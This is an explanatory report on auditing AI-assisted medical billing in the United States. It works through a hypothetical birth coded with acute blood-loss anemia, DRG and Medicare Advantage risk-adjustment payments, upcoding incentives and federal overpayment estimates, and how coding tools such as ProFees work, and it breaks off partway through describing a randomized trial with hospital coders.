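# Auditing AI-assisted medical billing codes: upcoding incentives, evidence highlights and enforcement

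## How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Medical coding means translating clinicians' notes about a patient into standard codes. Hospitals, doctors and health plans in the United States send these codes to whoever pays them, and the codes largely determine the amount. An auditor compares the codes on a bill with the patient's medical record, or chart, and judges whether the chart supports the bill.

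Software now does part of the work of translating charts into billing codes, either proposing codes for a person to approve or assigning them without anyone reviewing the case. Codes for sicker patients usually bring in more money, so a tool that slightly overstates sickness earns its buyer more than one that slightly understates it, even if nobody intended that. Many of these tools also highlight the passage in the chart on which a proposed code is based. The highlight may help a reviewer catch a code that pays too much, or it may mostly make such a code look justified. For an auditor trying to work out which, it helps to know how four words in a note become a payment of several hundred dollars.

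### The codes

Coders record diagnoses using ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) reports that it has around 68,000 codes, five times as many as the version it replaced. The code D62 stands for acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after a sudden loss of blood. Clinicians usually write "acute blood loss anemia" or ABLA instead, as ICD10monitor's *A Question a Day will Keep the Queries Away* points out, and the coder has to know that this means D62.

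Procedures have their own codes. Hospitals bill inpatient procedures with ICD-10-PCS, which has 79,258 codes in fiscal 2027 according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Doctors use Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), as do hospitals for most outpatient work. CPT includes the visit levels, or evaluation and management codes, which grade a consultation or an emergency visit mainly by how hard the medical decisions were. In the most general terms, Medicare prices a CPT code by multiplying its relative value units by a conversion factor in dollars, according to MedLearn Publishing's *PPCC Product Update Notice and Table 01 2026*. Each extra service and each step up in visit level therefore adds to the doctor's bill.

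For inpatient stays, Medicare pays most hospitals a fixed amount per admission, based on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates* counts 768 groups in Medicare's version, the MS-DRG, for fiscal 2027, down from 772 the year before. A program called a grouper assigns each stay to a group using the principal diagnosis, the procedures, the patient's age, sex and discharge status, and any secondary diagnosis that CMS has listed as a complication or comorbidity (CC) or a major one (MCC). For a full-term birth, the principal diagnosis is usually the delivery itself or whatever complicated it, and all other diagnoses are secondary.

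Each DRG has a relative weight, which expresses the average resources its patients need against the average for all Medicare patients. Optum's *eDRG 2027 Sample* adds that the average of these weights over all of a hospital's Medicare stays is its case-mix index, the usual one-number measure of how complex its patients are. Leaving local adjustments aside, the payment is:

payment = relative weight × (operating base rate + capital base rate)

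### One birth, from note to claim

In a hypothetical case, a woman gives birth vaginally at term and bleeds somewhat more than usual. By the next morning, her hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, has fallen from 12.1 to 9.4 grams per deciliter. She feels tired but well. The obstetrician writes, "Hemoglobin 9.4, start iron, recheck tomorrow."

That note contains a lab value and a treatment but no diagnosis, and a coder is not allowed to supply one. According to CCO's *Anemia (Blood Loss) and Polycythemia*, a guide from a company that trains coders, D62 requires a sustained fall in hemoglobin and the physician's own documentation linking the anemia to acute blood loss. So a clinical documentation specialist, often a nurse by training, reads the chart and sends the obstetrician a written question, known as a query, about what the low value means. The obstetrician answers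 "acute blood loss anemia" and signs. The patient's condition has not changed, but the chart now supports a diagnosis that it did not support before.

After discharge, the coder takes over. Dong and colleagues describe British health service guidance that divides the coder's job into four steps: analyse the record, find the right entry in the classification, assign the code and verify it. In this case, D62 also affects which other codes apply. An uneventful full-term delivery takes the code O80, but if there is a complication, the guidelines make it the principal diagnosis, even if it arose after the patient arrived. *OB Coding*, a physician's article for ICD10monitor, also treats a lone anemia code on an obstetric chart as a sign that O99.02, anemia complicating childbirth, is missing.

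The coder's software runs the grouper. The biller puts the result on a claim with the charges and insurance details, submits it, and follows up if the insurer rejects it. The insurer checks the claim against its rules and pays. It normally receives the codes and charges without the chart, so at this point it can't tell whether a D62 code is well supported. If anyone checks that, it is an auditor, who asks for the chart and reads it. Some auditors work for the hospital and review charts before the bill goes out, while others work for an insurer or the government and review them months or years after payment.

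Software can now enter this chain at several points. An ambient scribe turns the recorded conversation between clinician and patient into a clinical note. Code-suggestion software proposes codes that a person accepts, changes or rejects. In autonomous coding, software assigns the codes and sends the claim onward with no person reviewing that case.

### What the added code is worth

CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* (2025) sorts vaginal deliveries without sterilization or surgical scraping of the uterus into three tiers. A stay with any MCC goes to MS-DRG 805, one with a CC but no MCC goes to 806, and one with neither goes to 807. RapidClaims' *D62 Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*, a coding vendor's lookup page, lists D62 as a CC when it is a secondary diagnosis. CMS also publishes a long list of exclusions, which stop a CC from counting when it is too closely related to the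 principal diagnosis. An auditor should check the actual claim against that list. The arithmetic here assumes D62 is not excluded.

The weights below are the federal weights for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, from the pricing table in Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* files. The national base rates for that year were $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital, or $7,276.76 together, according to the *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* from IHA, the Illinois hospital association.

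| MS-DRG | Tier | Average stay | Weight | Payment | Above 807 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 807 | No CC or MCC | 2.2 days | 0.6742 | $4,906 | – |
| 806 | With CC | 2.7 days | 0.7540 | $5,487 | $581 |
| 805 | With MCC | 4.5 days | 1.0792 | $7,853 | $2,947 |

So if D62 is the only CC on the claim, it adds $581 to the payment for one delivery, a rise of just under 12 percent, and about $581,000 over 1,000 such deliveries. Medicare takes 2 percent off at the end under a standing budget cut called the sequester, which reduces these figures to $569 and about $569,000.

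The CC tier has a legitimate rationale, since women in it stay about half a day longer on average and cost more to look after. But the hospital receives the same $5,487 for our woman with the iron tablets as for one who needed a transfusion, because payment follows the tier. A second CC doesn't raise the payment, so D62 would add nothing if her chart already supported another CC. This is why auditors of DRG claims look first at stays where the tier depends on a single secondary diagnosis.

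Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, with new weights. The weights for stays from that date are on CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026), in a version reissued with a correction notice at the end of September. The base rates rose to $6,848.98 and $540.03. At those rates, the 2026 difference in weight between the two tiers would be worth $590, so the gap's order of magnitude holds unless the weights changed a lot.

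Actual payments also vary by place. In high-wage areas, 66 percent of the operating rate is adjusted for local wages, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). A hospital where wages are a fifth above the national average therefore gets about 13 percent more on the operating rate. For an extremely expensive stay, Medicare also pays 80 percent of the costs above a threshold. That threshold is about $49,000 more than the ordinary payment, far above the cost of a routine birth.

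Medicare pays for few births, since most of its members are over 65. The example still applies because other payers use Medicare's method and often its weights, as Kentucky Medicaid's files show, but with different base rates. A commercial insurer that had agreed to $15,000 per unit of weight would pay $1,197 extra for the same D62 code. The obstetrician's fee, billed separately under a CPT code, does not change.

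### Risk adjustment

In Medicare Advantage, the private form of Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays insurers a monthly amount for each member. CMS calculates it by multiplying a base amount by the member's risk score, which combines age, sex and a few other facts with the diagnoses that clinicians recorded the year before. This is called risk adjustment, and it is meant to give plans more money for sicker members. A recorded diagnosis can therefore increase the payment to the health plan.

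For illustration, suppose a plan's base payment is $1,000 a month and a chronic disease adds 0.3 to a member's risk score. One code for that disease then raises the plan's payments by $3,600 over the year, whether or not the member sees a clinician about it again.

Only some diagnoses affect a plan's risk score. CMS groups these into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), and D62 belongs to none of them in any of the models that HCC Buddy's *Acute posthemorrhagic anemia* covers. The same chart entry therefore raises the hospital's DRG payment but doesn't change the plan's risk score. This makes a list of "high-value codes" for hospital claims a poor guide to risk adjustment, and a list made for risk adjustment a poor guide to hospital claims.

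### Upcoding, under-coding and coding intensity

Upcoding means billing a code that pays more than the chart and the coding rules support. If the obstetrician had never answered the query and the claim had gone out with D62 anyway, that would be upcoding, whether the cause was fraud, haste or a badly tuned program. Some writers use the word only for deliberate cases, but the wider sense is more useful to an auditor because a chart rarely contains evidence of motive. Under-coding means leaving out a code that the chart supports, or billing a lower-paying one in its place. A hospital that bills MS-DRG 807 for a woman with well-documented acute blood loss anemia has under-coded and given up $581.

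Coding intensity is the number and severity of conditions that a hospital or plan codes for equally sick patients. It can rise without any false codes. For example, doctors on a maternity ward might treat mild anemia without recording it until the hospital hires documentation specialists, then record it every time. The claims would be accurate and payments would rise, though the women would be no sicker than before. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) look for this pattern in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, an analysis for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, by comparing coded severity with the treatment patients received. They report that a growing share of maternity claims include D62, the code for anemia from acute blood loss. Insurers have an interest in describing such growth as unearned, while hospitals can answer, sometimes correctly,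 that they were under-coding before.

### Why honest coders disagree

A chart often has a single correct coding, but less often than an outsider might expect. Dong and colleagues list the usual sources of error as incomplete records, subjective choices between codes, lack of expertise and data entry mistakes. The records are also hard to read. In one widely used American set of intensive care records, the discharge summary alone averages around 1,500 words and can exceed 10,000. These summaries are full of abbreviations and question marks that indicate doubt, and different documents for the same patient may contradict each other. A coder in the Scottish health service handles about 60 cases a day, which leaves seven or eight minutes for each.

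One word can decide whether D62 applies. If the obstetrician writes "blood loss anemia" and leaves out "acute", the classification sends the coder to D50.0, iron deficiency anemia from chronic blood loss. The clinical criteria also leave room for judgment. CCO quotes the World Health Organization's thresholds for anemia as hemoglobin below 11 in pregnant women and below 12 in women who are not pregnant, but a woman one day after giving birth doesn't fit clearly into either group. CCO's guide also says anemia can range from a laboratory finding without symptoms to life-threatening shock. Two careful people can disagree about whether a drop in hemoglobin that needed only iron tablets deserves a complication code, or whether a fall over two blood tests counts as "sustained".

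Dong and colleagues report that coding accuracy averaged around 83 percent across British studies, with single studies ranging from 50 to 98 percent. In Scotland's 2019–2020 assessment, coders got the main condition right 92.5 percent of the time at the level of the three-character code and 88.8 percent at the finer four-character level, but they under-coded about 20 percent of the common conditions. These figures predate the current generation of tools and come from a system where codes serve national statistics and planning much more than they do in the United States. I'd treat them as a rough sense of how well people code unaided and wouldn't apply the percentages to an American hospital.

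Accuracy rates also don't show the direction of the mistakes, which is what an auditor of payments most wants to know. Suppose two hospitals are each 94 percent accurate on D62, getting it wrong on 60 of 1,000 deliveries, and that D62 decides the payment tier every time. At the first, coders wrongly add it 30 times and wrongly omit it 30 times, so the overpayments and underpayments cancel out. At the second, all 60 errors are additions, and the hospital collects about $34,800 that it should not have.

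## Who gains from a higher code

Coding errors tend to raise payments partly because of who receives the money, which depends on the payment system. The hospital profits from code D62, but the obstetrician who signs it into the chart does not. The insurer that pays the bill loses money, though it may profit from other diagnoses in its Medicare Advantage business.

### Hospitals and doctors

DRG payment rises in tiers, so anyone who tunes a hospital's documentation software for revenue will direct it at stays with no CC yet, where a single code such as D62 adds $581. More codes can't raise payment for stays already in the top tier, and the hospital has a financial reason not to question a stay whose tier depends on one weak diagnosis.

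Doctors gain less per claim but on many more claims. If one step up in visit level pays an extra $40, a doctor with 4,000 visits a year who starts billing one visit in ten a level higher brings in an extra $16,000 a year. If the doctor is on a flat salary, the employer keeps that money. Insurers also have little reason to check such small differences, because paying a nurse $50 to read the note behind a $40 difference loses money even when the nurse finds an error.

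The obstetrician who answers the anemia query doesn't gain in this way from a false diagnosis, but she also has little reason to spend time on the question. If software has already drafted the answer the hospital wants, she can finish fastest by agreeing.

### Plans paid by risk score

The sums are larger in Medicare Advantage. The 20 most common payment categories are worth about $3,400 a year each on average, ranging from roughly $1,000 to $5,500, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly status report of the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

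*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure whose plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member. A chart review finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which has a risk-score weight of 0.186. CMS divides that weight by 1.067, a factor that keeps the average score at 1, and then subtracts 5.9 percent to allow for heavier coding by plans. The resulting 0.164 increases the plan's payment by $1,968 a year.

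Nothing in that case is false, since the man has the condition. The problem is that CMS estimates the weights from traditional Medicare, where the government mostly pays doctors by procedure and a doctor gains little by listing every diagnosis. When a condition goes unrecorded there, the cost of treating it is counted toward the conditions that doctors did record, which makes their weights too high. A plan that codes thoroughly is then paid for the extra codes at the inflated weights.

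Competition pushes reluctant plans to code more intensively too. In a MedPAC example, plans cover identical members who cost $900 a month each. A plan with an average risk score of 0.97 gets $15 per member per month to spend on extra benefits such as dental care. If it codes more intensively and raises its score to 1.03, it gets $52. A rival with the top quality rating and its bonus, but a score of 0.97, gets $49, slightly less than the lower-rated plan that codes more intensively.

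### Medical groups and vendors

Many plans pay medical groups a share of each member's premium and leave the group to cover the cost of care. If the share is 80 percent, a diagnosis worth $3,400 to the plan brings the group $2,720, so most of the gain goes to the group whose doctors write the charts. MedPAC describes a working paper by Meyers and colleagues on doctors who joined corporate primary care practices. Risk scores for these doctors' Medicare Advantage patients rose 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five, but neither the patients' use of care nor their risk scores calculated from prescriptions rose to match. If the doctors had been uncovering neglected illness, they would probably have treated some of it. Premium-sharing also gives doctors reasons to coordinate care and avoid wasteful treatment.

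Some plans pay doctors for codes more directly. They send a form listing diagnoses they have inferred from old claims and prescriptions and ask the doctor to confirm them, much as coding software suggests codes for a doctor to accept. They pay for each completed form or each diagnosis submitted.

A software vendor's gain from a higher code depends on its contract. A vendor that takes 15 percent of added revenue earns $87 whether its program finds a D62 that the coder missed or proposes one that the chart doesn't support. It earns nothing for flagging a D62 that should come off the claim. A flat fee weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the vendor still has to show a return when the contract comes up for renewal. If a tool costs $40,000 a year and adds D62 to 100 deliveries, it brings in $58,100, or $1.45 for every dollar spent. If it also took 20 unsupported codes off other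 deliveries, the return would drop to $1.16, although the claims would be more accurate. An auditor should ask for the contract and check whether the vendor refunds its fee when a payer takes the money back.

The same incentive operates at scale in Medicare Advantage chart reviews, in which a plan or its contractor searches members' records for diagnoses missing from the claims. MedPAC reports that some plans treat these reviews as a separate source of revenue, since the payments far exceed the wages of the nurses and assistants who read the charts. It also reports that some plans and vendors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in payments. It cites 2020 material from Optum and from Blue Health Intelligence, a data firm. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports that research by Blue Health Intelligence also attributed billions in extra spending to hospitals' AI coding.

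LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that vendors who sell to hospitals and doctors reject the blame for higher costs. They say their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the fault lies with the billing system. The same product can correct under-documentation and still be partly to blame for higher costs.

### How the federal estimates work

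MedPAC projects that risk scores in Medicare Advantage will be about 10 percent higher than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare in 2026. The law requires CMS to cut plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent to compensate, and CMS has never cut more than the minimum. That leaves scores roughly 4 percent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035), which MedPAC values at $22 billion for the year.

To reach this figure, MedPAC assumes that people alike in age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution are, on average, equally sick. It predicts plan members' scores from those four facts and attributes anything above the prediction to coding. The latest actual data are from 2024, when the gap was 14 percent. For each year since, MedPAC adds 0.7 points for the recent trend and subtracts 2.9 points for the phase-in of V28, a version of the risk model that dropped or limited diagnoses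 that plans record far more often than traditional Medicare does. The projection is uncertain, since a year earlier MedPAC expected 16 percent for 2025 and it now estimates 12 percent.

Differences in health alone do not easily explain why plans report some conditions more often than traditional Medicare. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used medical records and laboratory results and found that diabetes was more common among plan members, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet in the data that set payment, plans report obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56 percent more often. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), which compared 697 plan contracts with traditional Medicare, found an average score of 1.26 in 2021, against 1.07 for a comparable group,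 a gap of 18 percent under the older model.

Insurers say MedPAC exaggerates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, contrasts MedPAC's 10 percent estimate with the 1.5 to 2 percent in an analysis by CMS leaders. But KFF points out that the CMS analysts estimated the 2022 gap as if V28 had already applied, after the 5.9 percent cut. MedPAC's 10 percent is its estimate under the old model. Its estimate under V28 and after the cut is 4 percent, for 2026, and coding intensity tends to grow over time, so the remaining disagreement is small. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, argued that CMS had in effect rebutted MedPAC by keeping the cut at the legal minimum, but that decision did not measure the gap.

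*Medicare Advantage*, a report by the health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG), takes a different approach and starts from the records that carry each diagnosis. It covers health risk assessments, which are questionnaire-based check-ups often done in the member's home. Investigators searched the 2022 records for diagnoses that appeared only on an assessment, or on a chart review of one, with no other visit, test or procedure for the condition all year. Those diagnoses brought plans an estimated $7.5 billion in 2023, and 20 companies received 80 percent of it. CBS News reports that each in-home assessment generated about $1,869, compared with $365 for a visit to a doctor's office or other facility. The Inspector General acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a false diagnosis from a real one that nobody treated, though both are causes for concern.

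HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* reviewed the charts of 97 members who had an acute stroke diagnosis on a doctor's claim but not on any hospital record that year. None of the charts supported the code. Becker's *CMS may have overpaid MA plans $462M for unsupported acute stroke diagnoses* gives the sample's net overpayment as $187,122, or $1,929 a person. Across the roughly 240,000 members with the same pattern, that comes to about $464 million, close to the official estimate for 2021. The auditors chose a pattern they already suspected was unreliable, so the 100 percent error rate can't be assumed for other diagnoses.

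These totals measure different things, so they shouldn't be added together. A well-documented diagnosis that traditional Medicare would have missed counts toward MedPAC's coding intensity, but an auditor would find nothing wrong with it. An unsupported diagnosis that is equally common in both programs leads to an overpayment but adds nothing to coding intensity. MedPAC says the overlap is unknown.

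### Chart-review diagnoses from 2027

Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS will ignore diagnoses from audio-only appointments and unlinked chart reviews from 2027. An unlinked chart review is one that the plan does not tie to a particular visit or hospital stay. Diagnoses from these reviews will still count for members who switch from one insurer to another. CMS expects the chart-review rule to lower payments by 1.53 percent. JD Supra's *CMS CY 2027 Advance Notice Includes Flat Rate Increase And Modified Methodologies* put the effect of the original proposal at $7.12 billion.

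The rule leaves insurers several ways to raise risk scores. According to KFF, unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, and plans can still use a diagnosis if they link it to a visit. Fiedler (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, notes that unlinked reviews added 1.8 percent to risk scores in 2021, so CMS seems to have assumed in its estimate that insurers will recover very little by linking diagnoses to visits. Diagnoses found only on a home assessment also still count, since CMS did not accept the Inspector General's recommendation to restrict them. And CMS expects ordinary growth in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5 percent in 2027, more than the new rule lowers them.

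### Denials and downcoding

Payers can refuse a claim, demand repayment after an audit, or report suspected fraud, which can lead to penalties well above the original payment. Some doctors respond by coding low on purpose. HFMA quotes a study by the research firm Trilliant Health that lists fear of the False Claims Act, the main federal law against fraudulent billing, among the reasons doctors may have under-coded in the past.

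Some insurers also downcode automatically. When a program flags the visit level or diagnosis on a claim as too high, the insurer pays for a lower one, and the provider can appeal with the chart. The American Hospital Association's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) objects that these programs often cut payment without anyone reading the documentation, and that insurers often reverse their own decisions on appeal. For the $40 visit, reading the note costs the insurer too much, so it moves the cost of checking to the doctor, who may decide that an appeal isn't worth $40 either. An automatic cut can then stand whether or not it was correct. Because insurers gain from a lower code just as doctors gain from a higher one, an auditor should ask for a downcoding program's error rate in both directions, as for a coding tool.

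The AHA's stronger accusation is that insurers "want it both ways". Several large insurers have told investors or regulators that their members are getting sicker, which supports higher payments to the plans, while cutting what they pay hospitals because, they say, hospitals exaggerate how sick patients are. The AHA cites MedPAC's estimate of $40 billion in Medicare Advantage overpayments for 2025. MedPAC has since lowered that estimate to $28 billion, and it includes all extra coding, much of which may be well documented.

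Insurers say that MedPAC overstates the problem with their own coding. On hospitals' coding, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says that spending rose by about $942 million over two years without the extra treatment one would expect if patients were sicker. These positions can both be true, because a member can have more chronic disease than average and still come in for a simple visit that deserves a low code. They conflict when a plan refuses to pay a hospital for a complication because the chart doesn't support it, then submits the same diagnosis to CMS to raise the member's risk score. One of those two decisions is wrong, and an auditor with access to both sets of records can look for such cases.

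### The arithmetic of a doubtful code

Suppose a hospital has a delivery where D62 is arguable and the chart is thin. In money terms alone, the expected gain from adding the code is:

expected gain = A − p × (A + C)

Here A is the added payment, p is the chance that a payer catches the code and takes the money back, and C is the hospital's other costs if that happens, such as staff time and any penalty. The chances and costs below are invented for illustration.

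| Situation | A | p | C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light checking, no penalty | $581 | 5% | $150 | $544 |
| Heavy checking, no penalty | $581 | 40% | $150 | $289 |
| Light checking, penalty of twice the payment | $581 | 5% | $1,312 | $486 |
| Heavy checking, same penalty | $581 | 40% | $1,312 | −$176 |

Without a penalty, adding the code pays unless the chance of losing it exceeds 79 percent. The penalty lowers that break-even point to 31 percent. Repayment alone deters very little, because a hospital that gives back the $581 ends up roughly where it started.

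The odds have been even more lopsided in Medicare Advantage. For payment years through 2017, CMS audited about 5 percent of contracts a year, sampled 201 members from each, and recovered money only for the people in the sample. In a contract with 50,000 eligible members, an average member's chance of being sampled was about 1 in 5,000, so the expected repayment on a $3,400 diagnosis was 68 cents. CMS announced in 2025 that it would audit every contract, which would raise the expected repayment to about $14. Newer audits also target the members whose scores look most inflated, which makes finding a bad code more likely.

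The larger change would be extrapolation, in which CMS applies the sample's error rate to everyone eligible for the audit. A wrong code in that group would cost a plan, on average, about as much as it brought in. CMS adopted this in a 2023 rule, but Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in September 2025. CMS has appealed.

The formula treats the risk of detection as a financial cost, though knowingly billing an unsupported code is illegal however unlikely detection is. It also leaves out the effect on the patient, whose record keeps a diagnosis that later clinicians and insurers may rely on.

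It also assumes that each code's risk of detection is independent of the others. That is roughly right for a tired coder but quite wrong for software, which repeats the same mistake on every similar chart. If a hospital's tool has added 1,000 weak D62 codes and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the assumption implies that payers will catch about 50. They will more likely catch almost none until somebody notices the pattern and asks about all 1,000.

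The formula applies to the hospital, but the people who decide whether a tool suggests D62 at the first sign of anemia or only on strong evidence may work for the vendor. If the vendor takes a share of revenue and refunds nothing, its p is effectively zero.

The same arithmetic explains one-sided search, where reviewers look for codes to add but not for codes to remove. In the light-checking case, taking a doubtful D62 off a claim loses $581 for certain and avoids an expected cost of $37. MedPAC notes several lawsuits alleging that plans used chart reviews to look for new diagnoses without checking the ones they had already submitted.

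### Corrections that look like upcoding

Suppose two hospitals each buy a coding tool, and deliveries coded with D62 rise from 40 to 80 per thousand at both. If D62 decides the payment tier every time, each hospital gains $23,240 per thousand deliveries. Their case-mix indexes rise by the same amount, and both vendors advertise the same return. But at one hospital, coders had been missing anemia that the charts documented, while at the other, the tool is coding ordinary postpartum blood counts as a complication.

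Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association says insurers confuse more accurate recording of diagnoses with upcoding. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, thinks the truth about rising codes is "probably somewhere in between" sicker patients and higher bills for the same care. The AHA says hospitals' case-mix index rose about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 as the population aged and simpler cases moved to outpatient clinics. Those changes would raise average severity even if no hospital changed how it codes.

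Trilliant's researchers looked at six health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes and found visits shifting toward higher billing levels. They argued that fraud was an unlikely cause because it would take a conspiracy between tool makers or doctors across unrelated systems. They may well be right about fraud, but upcoding doesn't need a conspiracy. If several hospitals buy tools that favor higher codes by default, their codes will rise together.

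If coders had mostly been leaving codes out, as Scottish coders did with about a fifth of common conditions, an honest correction would consist mainly of additions. Even a large surplus of additions over removals therefore doesn't prove upcoding. The two hospitals differ in whether the charts support the 40 new codes.

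## Establishing what the coding tool does and where it can err upward

After a hospital's D62 codes double, an auditor may have thousands of charts to choose from. Knowing how the coding tool arrives at a code makes it much easier to decide which ones to pull. Vendors sell very different products as AI coding, and those products make different kinds of errors.

### From fixed rules to autonomous coding

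The oldest tools follow fixed rules. A programmer decides that the phrase "acute blood loss anemia" in a physician's note produces the code D62, and the program assigns that code every time. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025), a paper proposing a newer design, describes rule-based systems as transparent and unable to invent a code, but also as brittle, expensive to maintain and prone to missing much of what charts contain. The transparency helps auditors because a rule that favors higher codes is written down, like the automatic rule for emergency visits that led to a federal settlement with UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system.

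Classifiers learn from past discharge summaries and the codes that coders gave them, then score every code they know against each new summary. Easy-ICD, a Norwegian tool, shows the coder five to seven suggestions to choose from. *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that a hospital in Kaohsiung has used since February 2023. Its precision was 0.55, meaning that 45 of every 100 codes it proposed were ones the coders had not used. Its recall was 0.82, meaning that it proposed 82 of every 100 codes the coders had used. Most studies combine precision and recall into an F1 score between 0 and 1. Wrongly added codes and missed codes both lower that score, so of two tools with the same F1, one may mostly add wrong codes while the other mostly misses codes.

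Large language models can write out a code and a reason for it, but they do this badly without further training. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026), a team from the health records company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake raised a general model's F1 for exact diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70 by training it on artificial clinical notes. The score was 0.63 when the model also had to point to the right passage in the note. The test notes were also artificial and probably tidier than real ones.

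Most of these systems leave the decision to a person. Autonomous coding software assigns codes without one, though not for every claim. HFMA describes software that codes most claims itself and sends the minority it flags as doubtful to human coders. Autonomous coding is now available for hospital stays. *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that AKASA, a billing automation company, launched a product in October 2026 that handles both the codes and the documentation work behind them in under 90 seconds.

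### How widely hospitals use them

GAO, the agency that investigates for Congress, reports in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that code-suggestion tools are already in widespread use. Exact use is hard to measure because surveys combine coding with other uses of AI. GAO cites an American Medical Association survey that found the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

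In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66 percent a year earlier, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology. Use for billing grew faster, from 36 to 61 percent, but that figure includes predicting which claims insurers will deny, according to Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025). A more recent survey, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, counted AI applications of any kind and found that 75 percent of 120 health systems used at least one, up from 59 percent in 2025.

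The figures for autonomous coding are weaker. RevCycleIntelligence reported that around 60 percent of healthcare organizations used it or planned to, but the survey seems to date from 2023, and the figure includes organizations that had not yet adopted it. Fierce Healthcare's *Adoption of AI for hospital RCM surges* reports that 80 percent of health systems were "exploring, piloting or implementing" generative AI for billing in 2025, based on a survey that AKASA helped run. An auditor can reasonably assume that a large hospital has coding software and should ask what kind it is, which claims it is used for, and when the hospital started using it.

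### Inside one visit-level coder

In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, Oracle engineers Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how ProFees works, a language-model system that they put into a production health record. It assigns visit levels for outpatient and preventive visits.

A coder rates the medical decisions in an ordinary office visit as straightforward, low, moderate or high in complexity. The coder rates three elements, which are the problems the clinician addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk of the treatment, and the visit gets the highest level that at least two of them reach. For example, a man might come in about stable high blood pressure and leave with a prescription. One stable chronic illness counts as low, prescription drug management counts as moderate, and without any tests the data element is minimal. Two elements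 reach low, so the visit is low. If the note also lists his stable diabetes as a problem addressed that day, the problems element rises to moderate, and so does the visit.

ProFees gets to a code in six steps:

1. A language model takes the visit note, the patient's age and whether the patient is new, and decides what type of visit it was.
2. The program searches a database of visits that experts have already coded and explained, and pulls out the three most similar.
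3. With those as examples, the model rates problems, data and risk, and writes out its reasoning for each.
4. A further prompt for each element tells the model to act as a coding auditor and check the rating against a list of common mistakes, and the model revises it.
5. The program runs the rating and checking three times in parallel and takes the majority answer for each element. If all three runs differ, it takes the lowest.
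6. A conventional decision tree applies the two-out-of-three rule and produces the code with a written justification.

A physician or coder makes the final decision. The tie rule in step 5 is cautious and leans slightly downward, but a vendor could reverse it by changing one line of code, and the justifications would read just as well. In step 4, a checklist that covers only problems the model missed will push ratings up, while one that also covers whether the clinician really addressed each problem can push them down. Nassar and colleagues published templates but kept the production prompts confidential, so an auditor would need the hospital's contract to obtain them.

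In a test on 99 visits, ProFees chose the right code 36.85 percentage points more often than an unnamed commercial rule-based tool and 4.73 points more often than the best single prompt tested. The paper reports only these gains, not absolute accuracy, and it counts codes as right or wrong without separating those that were too high from those that were too low. One expert decided which codes were right. On the 117 visits used for development, that expert disagreed with the professional coder's final billing code on 65, or 56 percent, so the correct visit level is itself rather uncertain.

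Oracle (2026) announced in August that automated professional fee coding was available in the United States. According to Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*, the product works from the conversation between clinician and patient, and the clinician confirms the code. ProFees, as published, works from the written note. An auditor should ask whether the installed version uses the conversation or the note, because a code needs support in the chart and a clinician may discuss a condition without recording it.

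### What the workplace trials measured

GAO cites one developer's figure of more than 95 percent accuracy at a five-hospital system but warns that few independent studies exist. Two randomized trials have tested coding tools with professional coders.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger study, which ran for 13 weeks in late 2024 at the Kaohsiung hospital whose classifier Lu and colleagues describe. Eleven certified coders enrolled, but one who was close to retirement refused the AI interface and left. The other ten rotated weekly between coding by hand and coding with suggestions from one of three models: a classifier called HAN, and two language models, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral. The software timed each case from when the coder opened the interface to when they pressed save. After filtering, 10,688 discharge summaries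 remained.

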